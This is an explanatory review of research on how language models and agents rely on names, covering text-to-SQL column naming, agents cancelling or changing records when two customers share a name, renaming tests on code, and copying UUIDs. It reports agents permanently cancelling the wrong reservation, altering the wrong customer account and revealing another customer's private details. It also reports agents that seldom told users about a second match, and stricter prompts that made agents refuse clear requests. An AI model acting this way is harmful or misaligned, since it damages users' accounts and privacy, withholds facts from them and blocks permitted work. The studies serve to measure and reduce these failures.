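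A descriptive name can also mislead. One question asks for the nationality of a customer who spent a certain amount on a certain day. After several changes to the database, including renaming, the model returned the country code of the filling station. Zhang and colleagues blame the new table name, Energy_Stations, which seemed plausible but pointed to the wrong table. (The reference answer returns a column called Segment, which doesn't sound like a nationality either.)

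Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EGREFINE*, measured how much bad column names lower accuracy and how much repairing them helps. They used a version of Spider with 691 column names abbreviated, such as "cntry" for "country". A model proposed three new names for each unclear column. The researchers then ran the relevant questions with each candidate and kept a new name only if it raised accuracy on those questions by at least 5 points. The table gives the percentage of 2,853 questions that each of three text-to-SQL systems answered correctly. All three systems ran on Qwen3.5-27B.

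| System | Original names | Abbreviated names | New names, untested | New names, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| DIN-SQL | 80.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| MAC-SQL | 63.8 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.2 |

Abbreviated names lowered the systems' scores by 1.9 to 4.2 points, and replacing them with tested new names recovered 0.6 to 2.6 points. Two of the three systems did worse with untested new names than with the abbreviations, so names that look better to a language model are evidently not always easier for it to use.

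The gains for C3 and DIN-SQL are probably somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues used those two systems to select the names. MAC-SQL, which was not used in the selection, gained the least, but it gained 3.6 points when a later test included it in the selection. On BIRD, a benchmark with more natural databases, the procedure changed only 28 of 798 columns and added 0.2 to 1.2 points. On 96 new BIRD questions that were not used to choose the names, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.0%, a difference of one question.

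Wang and colleagues also tested whether the same information helps when it is in a comment instead of the name. They kept the abbreviated names and added a short comment to each unclear column, for instance that gf holds a country's form of government. With C3, comments raised accuracy by 1.65 points, new names by 2.63, and both together by 3.86. The comparison favors the new names, because the researchers had tested those beforehand but not the comments. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what a column contains, whether in the name or in a comment.

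### Clear column names and the choice of key

These experiments change only the names of columns, so the right column for matching customers stays the same. A higher score shows that the model interpreted the database better, but not that it favors matching customers by name over matching them by ID.

Clearer column names could even make a model more likely to choose opaque keys. Suppose a customer table has columns c1, c2 and c3, containing 5821, Ana Silva and ana@example.com. The name and email address are easy to recognize from their values, but 5821 could be a customer number, a postcode or an account balance. Renaming c1 to customer_id shows which it is and gives the model a reason to group by it. Renaming the other two columns adds much less information.

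Wang and colleagues also left most of the relevant columns out of their test. Their procedure does not rename foreign keys independently, and it skips columns that have the same name and type in several tables, because these probably join the tables. If it renames a primary key, it gives every foreign key that refers to it the same new name, so the correct joins stay the same. Zhang and colleagues did rename keys, but they scored whether the final answer was right, and those scores don't measure how often a model chose a name where an ID was available. Experiments that rename variables in program code have a similar limit.

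Both columns in the Ana Silva query already have clear labels, so better column names would probably not stop a model from mistakenly grouping by customers.name instead of customers.id. To detect a preference for names there, researchers would have to record which column the model groups by on questions that give no other reason to choose the name.

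## Two customers with the same name: which record agents act on

The query that merges the two Ana Silvas produces a wrong report, which someone can still correct. An agent with tools can do more damage, because it may cancel one Ana's order at the other's request. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act on a record when a second record fits the same description.

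### Cancelling the reservation for Sophia Silva

In the running example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent has three tools. The first searches reservations by passenger name, the second fetches a reservation by its ID, and the third permanently cancels a reservation by its ID. The agent's standing instructions are one sentence about its role as a travel assistant.

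The researchers wrote 16 templates of this kind across 14 domains. In each, they varied how many records fit the description and what the search returned. When two records fit, they have the same name but different IDs and details. Nothing in the request favors either, so an agent that cancels one without asking is guessing.

Zhao and colleagues set a standard for when an agent may act. The request assumes that exactly one reservation matches the name. Before acting, the agent must confirm this or have the user settle it. Otherwise, it must tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Here the cancellation is permanent and the user sends only one message, so an agent should never act when two records match.

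They tested 36 earlier agents, built on models from many vendors, and ran each 80 times per condition, five times per template. They also ran the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the action.

| Matching records | What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
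|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Two | The first record only | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Two | The first record, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Two | The first record only, a limit given in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier agents acted in 80% of runs with one record on average, but the rate varied widely between agents. Mistral Large 3 acted in only 8% of those runs because it usually asked a question even when nothing was unclear. A low rate with two records therefore doesn't always show that an agent can tell an ambiguous request from a clear one. Among 18 agents that reliably acted on a single record, the average fell from 97% with one record to 65% when a second record was counted and 24% when it was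 listed.

Even when the full list showed both reservations, Llama 4 Maverick acted in 98% of runs. The wording of the request also mattered. When the user first asked to cancel another passenger's reservation, which was unique, and then added Sophia Silva's, 29 of the 36 agents acted on her name in at least a third of runs despite the full list. In 87% of all the runs with an action, the agent acted on both matching records, so it would have cancelled two flights for a user who asked to cancel one.

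### Knowing about a record without opening it

When the count is two, the agent can't assume that only one reservation fits, and it can fetch the second with one more search. Most earlier agents did so in fewer than half of their runs. The earlier agents acted in 8% of runs (72 of 855) when they opened the second reservation and in 74% (1,496 of 2,025) when they did not.

The agents chose whether to open the record, so a cautious agent may be more likely both to open it and to hold back. But among runs of the same agent on the same template, the difference still averages about 48 points.

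Most of these agents could tell how many records matched. When asked how many fit the description, Qwen3 Coder Next answered two in 99% of runs, yet it acted in 95% of the runs where it was able to act. Several models mentioned the count in their reasoning before they acted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a similar gap in question answering, where models could often recognize an ambiguous question but rarely asked the user to clarify it. Asking a model about duplicate names is therefore a poor way to find out how it will handle them.

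Logs from real use also suggest that agents rarely look further. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined sessions in which coding agents received search results cut to a fixed length. The agents never requested the next part. Those logs come from a single piece of software, though, and overlooking a file is usually less serious than cancelling the wrong flight.

Unlike the earlier agents, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra opened the second record in every run where the search result included a count, and they then acted on neither record. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 listed the route, date and fare of both reservations and asked which one to cancel. None of the three models made the mistake when the search result contained a count or a full list.

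### Why no agent can avoid a collision it cannot detect

When the search returned only the first match, the newest models acted in 93 to 100% of runs, almost exactly as often as when there was only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent cannot avoid treating the two situations alike if its lookups cannot distinguish them.

Suppose one airline has a single Sophia Silva reservation, FR-5113, and a second airline has two, but the second airline's search always returns only FR-5113. If every other lookup also gives the same results at both airlines, the agent sees the same text. Its next step can depend only on that text, so an agent that cancels 98% of the time at the first airline will also cancel 98% of the time at the second. It can avoid the error at the second airline only by asking just as often at the first, where the question is unnecessary.

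The general version covers lookups that differ slightly. Let α₁ and α₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts before asking anything, with one record and with two. Then

|α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε

where ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of possible transcripts. If a clue to the second record turns up in only 5% of runs and everything else is identical, the acting rates can differ by at most 5 points.

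The same reasoning applies to safeguards, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that checks each action. If the lookups are identical in the two situations, a safeguard must reduce how often the agent acts by the same amount in both. Telling the situations apart requires new information, from another lookup or from the user.

The results are close to what the bound predicts. With a first-match search, every earlier agent acted at a rate within 12.5 points of its rate with one record. The fit need not be exact, because the records' IDs and details varied between runs. It would be unfair to blame an agent for acting in the plain first-match condition, because the tool had the same description as the full search. An agent that trusted this description would conclude that only one reservation existed.

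A note that more records may exist gives the agent a reason to ask, but it doesn't show whether a second record exists. The newest models mostly asked when they saw the note, and did so just as often when there was only one reservation. Most earlier agents continued without asking.

### More reasoning and a stricter prompt

Extra reasoning helps when the agent has something to find. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at three levels of reasoning effort and gave it the search that returns one record and a count.

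| Reasoning effort | Opened the second record | Acted with two records | Acted with one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 95% | 100% |
| Medium | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| High | 95% | 3% | 96% |

The model became safer with almost no loss of useful work. Its low-effort mistakes happened mostly because it hadn't checked for duplicate names. It was able to handle them, since all three settings use the same model.

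Instructions had a more mixed effect. The researchers added a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorize. For descriptions that fit more than one record, the line read "do not choose for them; tell them what you found and ask". With a counted second record, this cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But it also made many of them refuse clear requests. With one record in full view, the average rate of acting fell from 80% to about 45%.

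With the line, only seven of the 36 agents kept acting when there was one record and mostly stopped when there were two. Another 16 acted on at most a quarter of clear requests. As the bound predicts, the line could not help when the search returned only the first match. With that search, it lowered the rate of acting on a single record by more than 20 points for 23 agents, and each agent's rates with one and two records stayed within 9 points of each other.

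For 13 of the earlier agents, the researchers also made the action reversible and gave the agents a tool to restore the record. An agent could then act first and mention the other match later. Some agents acted more often, but of the 12 that acted when the search gave a count, 11 told the user about another match in at most half of those runs.

### When the user says there is only one

A false statement from the user can also make agents more likely to act. When the researchers added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request, the rate of acting with a counted second record rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 reliable agents. For one of them, GLM-4.7, the share of runs in which it opened the second record fell from 79% to 5%, and the share in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%.

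Agents were much better at checking claims about the record they were going to change. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder, for example, and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed that it held one item. The 27 agents that reliably acted when such claims were true went ahead in 28% of runs when the record gave a count and 29% when it listed the item. Without the user's claim, they went ahead in 67% and 69% of runs. The false claim made agents more careful here, apparently because it gave them something to check.

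Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check what a user says about the record they are working on, but trust what the user says about other records unless they can see those too. They offer this only as one interpretation, because the two sets of tasks differ in several ways. If it is right, it helps explain why agents would use a name as a key. Whether a name is unique depends on all the other records, which the agent may not be able to see. The newest models, however, read both reservations despite the user's claim and never acted.

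### Turning a name into an ID

The study does not test whether agents prefer names to opaque identifiers. In the reservation task, the user supplies only a name, so the agent can't choose between a name and a reservation number. The cancellation tool accepts only an ID, so the agent has to use the name to find one. An agent that cancels the wrong flight passes the tool a valid ID, but it has wrongly assumed that the name led to only one.

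An agent could make this assumption without favoring readable fields. It would make the same mistake if a search by an opaque code returned the first of two matching records and the agent took it to be the only one. The researchers varied what the search returned but always used a readable description, so their results can't show whether agents trust names more than codes.

Most agents stopped when the full list showed them two IDs beside the same name, which is some evidence against a strong tendency to treat a shared name as proof of identity. They evidently treated the records as different reservations, though not necessarily as belonging to different people. The retail experiment isolates the confusion of two customers, but this task doesn't, because one Sophia Silva could have booked two flights.

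### A second customer in a retail benchmark

For that experiment, the researchers adapted tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service while another model plays the customer. One lookup takes a customer's name and zip code and returns the user ID of the first match. No two of the benchmark's 500 customers share both, so the first match is normally the only one.

The researchers added a customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request, but with a different street, email address and set of orders. They did this for 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on each, giving 1,131 conversations per condition. When the added customer came first in the shop's records, agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in 23% of conversations, usually without ever questioning whether they had the right account. They also revealed some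 of the other customer's private details in 93% of conversations, and task completion fell from 65% to 10%.

When the added customer came second, the agents made no changes to the wrong account and leaked no private details, and completion returned to 67%, so their apparent reliability depended on the order in which the shop stored its customers.

Claude Opus 5.5 also made the mistake in 11 of 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol did in 7 of 40. In the earlier task, the lookup gave a count of reservations and both models opened every one, but this lookup gave no count. More reasoning made little difference for gpt-oss-120b, which changed the wrong account in 20 of 87 conversations at low effort and 17 at high effort.

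The added customer's account contained none of the orders the user was asking about, so a careful agent could have noticed that something was wrong after reading it. The IDs may have made this harder. In one conversation, the lookup returned yara_muller_5139 for a user named Yara Muller. The name in that ID matches both customers and only the digits differ, so an agent could easily mistake the ID for confirmation that it had found the right person. This is a guess, because the experiment had no version with fully opaque IDs.

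Agents had little freedom to choose a better key. Of the 87 users, 59 had only a name and zip code. The other 28 also had a user ID, order number or street address, but the shop's written rules have agents identify customers by email address or by name and zip code. An agent that searched by name was following those rules, so the wrong-account rate doesn't measure preference.

### Changing the lookup

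The researchers next changed the lookup. In these runs, the simulated user also knew the street address on the account and would give it if asked. The table shows percentages of 1,131 conversations with the 13 earlier agents, in which the added customer came first in the shop's records.

| What the lookup returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
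|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 25.8 | 92.0 | 11.8 |
| Every match | 6.5 | 38.3 | 50.3 |
| Every match, with a partly hidden street address | 1.9 | 12.6 | 63.0 |
| An ID only after the user's street matches | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |
| The right customer, with no second customer present | – | – | 66.0 |

Returning every match made most of the errors visible to the agent, which is the main argument for such lookups. But agents then tended to read both profiles to work out which was right, and often repeated details from the wrong one. Hiding part of each house number reduced this problem, but agents then read out both addresses so the user could choose, and named the other customer's street in about two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

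In the most successful lookup, which the researchers call a street check, the shop's server compares the records instead of the agent. If two customers match, the lookup returns an error requesting a street address. The agent passes on the user's answer, and the server returns an ID only if exactly one account fits. The agent never sees the other customer's record. This design guarantees the two zeros if the user is truthful, so the more informative result is that completion did not suffer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol also completed nearly as many tasks as they did with one customer, 35 and 29 of 40 compared with 36 and 31.

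Like an email address, a street address is a readable field that can change. The check works because the server uses the address to tell two known accounts apart and then gives the agent an ID. Anyone who knows the address can pass, so the check doesn't prove identity. The researchers did not try it with users who lied or who didn't know their street. They also did not test a simpler alternative, in which the lookup returns every match and a prompt tells the agent to ask for the street.

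Asking for a detail helps only if the answer can tell the accounts apart. In the original tasks, the simulated user did not know any email address but often picked one that the agent had read out. When the lookup returned every match, the earlier agents made 67 wrong-account changes after they had questioned the account. In 64 of these, the user had given an apparently helpful answer, such as a detail from the wrong account or a confirmation of the agent's choice.

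Adding caution to the instructions did not remove the need for a better lookup. The researchers added a note to the first-match lookup that other matches were possible, and a rule that such a result does not identify the customer. Together, the note and the rule stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol from changing any wrong accounts. But when only one customer was present, the two models completed a combined 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67.

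*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) reports a similar trade-off across 60 office tasks and five models. When agents had to choose a target, they always picked the right tool but picked the wrong person, file or event in 24 to 26% of runs, and in 20% of runs on tasks where people or things shared a name. Letting agents hold back unless one candidate clearly fit eliminated these errors, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 32%. Even if holding back counts as a success on tasks with no single right target, the rate fell from 74% to 40%. The 20% figure comes from agents that were not allowed to ask, so it is weak evidence of how often they would make the mistake in normal use.

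### How many tools hide a second match

To see how often deployed tools could cause this problem, Zhao and colleagues had a model annotate the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among tools for real services that limit the number of results, 40% gave no sign that more records existed. Usually the service had supplied that information and the tool discarded it. For example, a tool for listing Stripe customers drops the field that shows whether there are more.

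Most of these tools return at least ten records, though, so two customers with the same name would normally both appear. The annotators found only four clear cases of a tool that returns just the first of several possible matches, three of them in benchmarks. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the survey can't show how common the fault is in practice. But it gives no reason to think that the 23% error rate is typical of deployed agents.

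None of the surveyed benchmark tools that limited their results indicated whether there were more matches. Tau-bench originally had no customers who shared a name and zip code, so an agent could get full marks on it while treating that combination as unique. Training in such environments would not discourage this assumption, and neither would training on text-to-SQL data in which no names repeat.

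## What happens when names in program code are changed

Changing the names in program code is a more general way to test how heavily models rely on names, because it doesn't change what the program does. In a renaming test, researchers give a model versions of a program that differ only in the names they use, then compare its answers. For example, the three Python functions below do the same thing.

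```python
# Original names
def total_paid(payments):
    total = 0
    for payment in payments:
        total = total + payment
    return total

# Anonymous names
def func0(para0):
    var0 = 0
    for var1 in para0:
        var0 = var0 + var1
    return var0

# Misleading names
def count_users(users):
    count = 0
    for user in users:
        count = count + user
    return count
```

Given the numbers 5, 10 and 20, each function returns 35. Python uses a variable's name only to identify which value a line refers to, so replacing "total" with "var0" everywhere doesn't change the result. But a reader who trusted the names in the third version would expect it to count three users and return 3.

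Some names can't be changed freely. A call to an outside library must use the library's name for the function, and some programs look up variables by name while they run. Careful renaming tests leave these names unchanged.

### Four tasks under four sets of names

An early test, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), found that nonsense and misleading names had a significant effect on CodeBERT, a small model for code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test called Face/Off. They changed only the names that each program defined itself, and checked that its structure otherwise stayed the same. They used four versions of each program, with its original names, names of similar meaning, placeholders such as func0 and var0, or misleading names from an unrelated program.

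Three of the four main tasks used 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their descriptions. Models had to judge whether a description fitted a function, find a function from its description, or summarize a function in one sentence. In the fourth task, they had to complete a solution to a problem from the HumanEval benchmark, given its first lines but not the problem's description. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and several smaller ones.

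The table shows the scores of GPT-4o-mini and, for the search task, of OpenAI's Text-embedding-3. The search score would be 100 if the right function always ranked first and 50 if it always ranked second. The summary score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference description.

| Task | Original names | Similar words | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a description (% correct) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
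| Find a function (search score) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarize a function (overlap score) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Complete a function (% passing tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Misleading names produced the lowest score for every model on every task. The four larger models lost 17 to 23 points when judging whether descriptions were correct, a task where guessing would score 50%. Most of the loss came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of them with the original names and 39% with misleading ones.

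Replacing names with placeholders hurt code completion much less than replacing them with misleading names. All four models did better with placeholders than with words of similar meaning. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 89.4% with placeholders, 86.2% with the original names, and 57.5% with misleading names.

### Whether answers follow the wrong meaning

A model's score could fall simply because the names are odd. To test whether the wrong names were steering the answers, Shen, Xi and colleagues showed each model a function with two descriptions. One was correct, and the other described the program the misleading names came from.

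With the original names, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description 99.0% of the time. Placeholders made no difference, but misleading names lowered its accuracy to 76.1%. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 behaved similarly. These three models could evidently recognize the functions without meaningful names, but misleading names still made them choose the wrong description in 21 to 27% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, barely better than guessing.

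The summaries also moved toward the wrong meaning. They resembled the other program's description more than a random one, though they stayed closer to the correct description. In one completion task, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes the average distance of some numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholders, but when the function was named even_odd_count, it wrote code that counted even and odd numbers.

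### When the code already contains the answer

Names can be a reasonable clue in these tasks, since a function's name and its description often express the same purpose. Shen, Xi and colleagues therefore added a control with 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, could be inferred from the surrounding code without the name. For instance, a variable that starts as an empty list is a list, whatever it is called.

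| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

In the control, renaming had small effects in both directions, none of them statistically significant. Models seem to rely on names less when the code itself determines the answer. But the control renamed only one variable at a time, while the main tasks renamed many, which may explain part of the difference in results. The researchers also selected easy cases, so the result may not hold where the evidence is harder to find.

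### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old, so the sizes of the Face/Off effects are mainly of historical interest. Tests on later models still show that names matter, but for more than one reason.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to summarize Python classes and had GPT-4o score the summaries. Without descriptive names, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. Summaries of competition programs changed much less, probably because variables in those programs usually have one- or two-letter names already.

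The models also had to predict what a program would output, which in principle doesn't require descriptive names. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on 96 competition programs.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 |
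| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |

Look-alike strings, made of characters that are hard to tell apart, hurt all four models' performance the most. Misleading words hurt it less and made almost no difference for GPT-4o. The models' main problem here seems to have been mixing up similar meaningless strings, rather than being misled by wrong names. On 37 more complex classes, the pattern was less regular.

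Familiar names may also help a model recall a memorized answer. When Le, Pham and colleagues changed the inputs to the competition programs, GPT-4o still gave the output for the old inputs 13 times with the original names, but only twice with misleading ones.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of familiarity in coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from well-known open-source projects, and translated each project's own names into other words. For example, QuerySet could become LedgerSuite. They translated the agents' commands back before running them, so the software didn't change.

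| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with new names | Increase in actions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that appeared after the model's release. This time they also reworded the problems and rearranged and rewrote some of the code. On the older benchmark, this full set of changes had lowered the model's score from 46.8% to 35.6%. On the new problems, the model solved 17.3% both with and without the changes. This suggests that the earlier drop came largely from making familiar material unfamiliar. The evidence is weak, though, because 17.3% is only 19 problems, and a proportional drop would have been only four or five problems.

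The newest agents still use names to match pieces of code. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two classes that performed almost the same calculation. The agents had to move the shared lines into one place and leave only the differences in the two classes. The researchers disguised the shared lines in five ways, such as reordering them and renaming variables. They then tried removing one disguise at a time, and every agent improved most when the variables kept their names.

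This task resembles matching records, because an agent must decide which line in one class corresponds to which line in the other. But a shared variable name was a correct clue here, so the result shows that the agents benefit from names, not that they trust names too much.

### Searching for code without its names

Agents that work on large projects may depend on a search tool to find the relevant code. Such tools often use an embedding model, which turns each piece of text or code into a list of numbers that can be compared to find close matches. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested embedding models on 1,245 pairs, each containing a function from a real C or C++ project and a description of it. Language models wrote the descriptions and were instructed to leave out the names in the code.

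The researchers replaced the names with neutral placeholders such as func_a, or with random strings. The table shows how often the right function came first in the search results.

| What the function depends on | Search model | Original names | Neutral names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard types and functions only | Voyage-code-3 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| Standard types and functions only | OpenAI | 71.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% |
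| The project's own types | Voyage-code-3 | 85.9% | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| The project's own types | OpenAI | 71.9% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| The project's own helper functions, with their code shown | Voyage-code-3 | 74.4% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| The project's own helper functions, with their code shown | OpenAI | 66.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

The losses were smallest for functions that used only standard types and functions. When a function depends on the project's own types, the names of those types may be the best evidence of what it does, and a person might struggle without them too. So the large drops don't all reflect a failure to understand visible logic. Neutral names probably did less harm than random ones in most cases because func_a still identifies a function and var_b a variable.

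These are search models rather than agents. An agent can read several results before it chooses one, but a poor search could still leave the right code out of those results.

### Wrong names beside correct comments

A model can also understand what code does and still write the wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn scrambled JavaScript into readable code. Some names in the original were plausible but wrong, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes points apart. Wrong names survived in all 13 baseline runs across two programs.

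In 15 of the 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked for this pattern, the model used a wrong name in the code but correctly described the operation in a comment or explanation. When the code was already readable, the model corrected wrong names. The model may have treated the task as recovering the original text, in which case keeping the names was reasonable. The samples are small, and the person who designed the programs also judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

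### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

Shen, Xi and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to make models less dependent on names. One included examples of renamed code with correct answers. The other warned the model that names might have been altered and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Used separately or together, these prompts improved several scores on code with misleading names and hardly affected scores on the original code, but did not close the gap between the two sets of scores.

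The researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models, training them further on examples of the task. The table shows summary scores after training on code with its original names, code with placeholders, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Model | Training code | Test: original names | Test: misleading names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original names | 19.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.5 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
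| CodeBERT | Mixture | 19.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CodeT5 | Original names | 22.6 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.9 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| CodeT5 | Mixture | 22.7 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original names | 22.2 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Placeholders | 20.7 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixture | 21.3 | 13.2 | 8.2 |

Training on placeholders roughly halved the gap, but all three models became worse at summarizing ordinary code. The mixture avoided most of that decline but helped little with misleading names.

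Fine-tuning had uneven results in code search too. For CodeT5+, an older and weaker model, training on neutral names nearly closed the gap between its scores with original and neutral names on the simplest functions. Its search score rose from 58.8 to 74.5 with the original names and from 40.2 to 72.7 with neutral ones. A gap of 22 points remained for functions that used a project's own types. OASIS, a stronger model, got worse at finding those functions under both sets of names. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is not enough.

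### Names also guide and mislead people

Programmers choose names to explain what code does, so it would be odd if models ignored them. In the experiment behind *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers looked for errors in short pieces of code. They found semantic errors about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding the program. As in the type-inference control, names mattered less when the task didn't require them.

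Bad names mislead people as well. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six real functions did, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the functions, the original names gave no significant advantage. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, Feitelson (2021) adds that several developers made mistakes, all while reading the original names. Some of those names were apparently worse than single letters, although the programmers who chose them presumably meant them to help.

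Feitelson also describes an experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich in which programmers had to fill in a missing < or > sign. One program computed a minimum but stored it in a variable named max, and the only clue that it was a minimum was the variable's large starting value. Feitelson objects that the misleading name was prominent while the clue was easy to miss. The same objection applies to some renaming tests on models, because these tests replace many names at once with words that all suggest the same wrong answer.

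*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with people on the same 20 short functions. The human results came from an earlier study of 50 computer science undergraduates. The table shows how often each group, and the two strongest of the small open models, predicted the right output.

| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
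| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate programmers | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Experts | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Both models handled uninformative names well, but their scores fell by 11 to 12 points with misleading ones. Misleading names also lowered the scores of the less experienced students, while the experts did better with them. The experts were only some of the 50 students, so their improvement may be due to chance. The study doesn't show how the strongest current models compare with experienced professionals.

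### From reading code to choosing a key

The renaming tests show that language models give considerable weight to names when they read code, and sometimes follow a name even when it conflicts with what the code does. Choosing a key when writing code is a different task, and none of these tests gave a model a choice between a readable field and an opaque identifier that could each link two records. The tests also changed the names of variables and functions, whereas an email address and a UUID differ in their values.

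Reliance on names could still make an agent more or less likely to choose a readable field over an opaque identifier. In Stripe's payment record, for example, the name customer_email makes the field's contents obvious, but client_reference_id doesn't reveal that the field may hold the application's user ID. An agent that relied on the names might use the email address because it didn't recognize the better key.

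The type-inference control suggests that clear evidence in the code can reduce the influence of names. A database definition that declares user_id as the primary key is such evidence, but no one has tested whether it would outweigh a misleading column name when an agent chooses a key.

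## Long random identifiers in tool calls

Renaming tests change what fields are called, but an agent that uses tools also has to handle the values in them. To refund a payment, it may have to read a customer's UUID in one tool's answer and write the same 36 characters in its call to another. If models often get this wrong, an agent has a practical reason to use names instead, even without a preference for readable fields. (An agent that writes code doesn't face this problem, because it types the column name user_id and not the UUIDs in the column.)

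### Copying a UUID token by token

A model builds all its text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A common word is often a single token, but the model has to assemble a random string from short pieces. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale ran a UUID through OpenAI's tokenizer and counted 24 tokens. English takes about 1.25 tokens per word, so a UUID uses as many tokens as about 19 English words, while a three-digit number uses one.

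The model writes these tokens one at a time, and at each step it has to find its place in the original. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A model could track position, writing the tenth token of the copy by looking up the tenth token of the original. Or it could match the context, so that after writing 9d4e it would look for 9d4e earlier in the text and write whatever came next. Wen and colleagues trained small models to copy strings of 0s and 1s and found that the models mixed the two methods. They conjecture that large models do the same.

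Matching works well for a single random UUID because its short stretches rarely repeat, but it is harder in a long list. Ignoring hyphens, 100 UUIDs contain about 2,900 stretches of four hexadecimal digits. There are 65,536 possible stretches of that length, so a given stretch in the list has roughly a 4% chance of also appearing elsewhere in it. Matching six digits would reduce this to about 0.02%.

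Some identifiers overlap by design. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that tools show agents counters and time-based identifiers as well as random ones. A version 7 UUID begins with its time of creation, so records created in the same millisecond share their first 12 digits. A model that relied on matching could then continue with the wrong record. Wen and colleagues did not test identifiers, so this is only a plausible risk.

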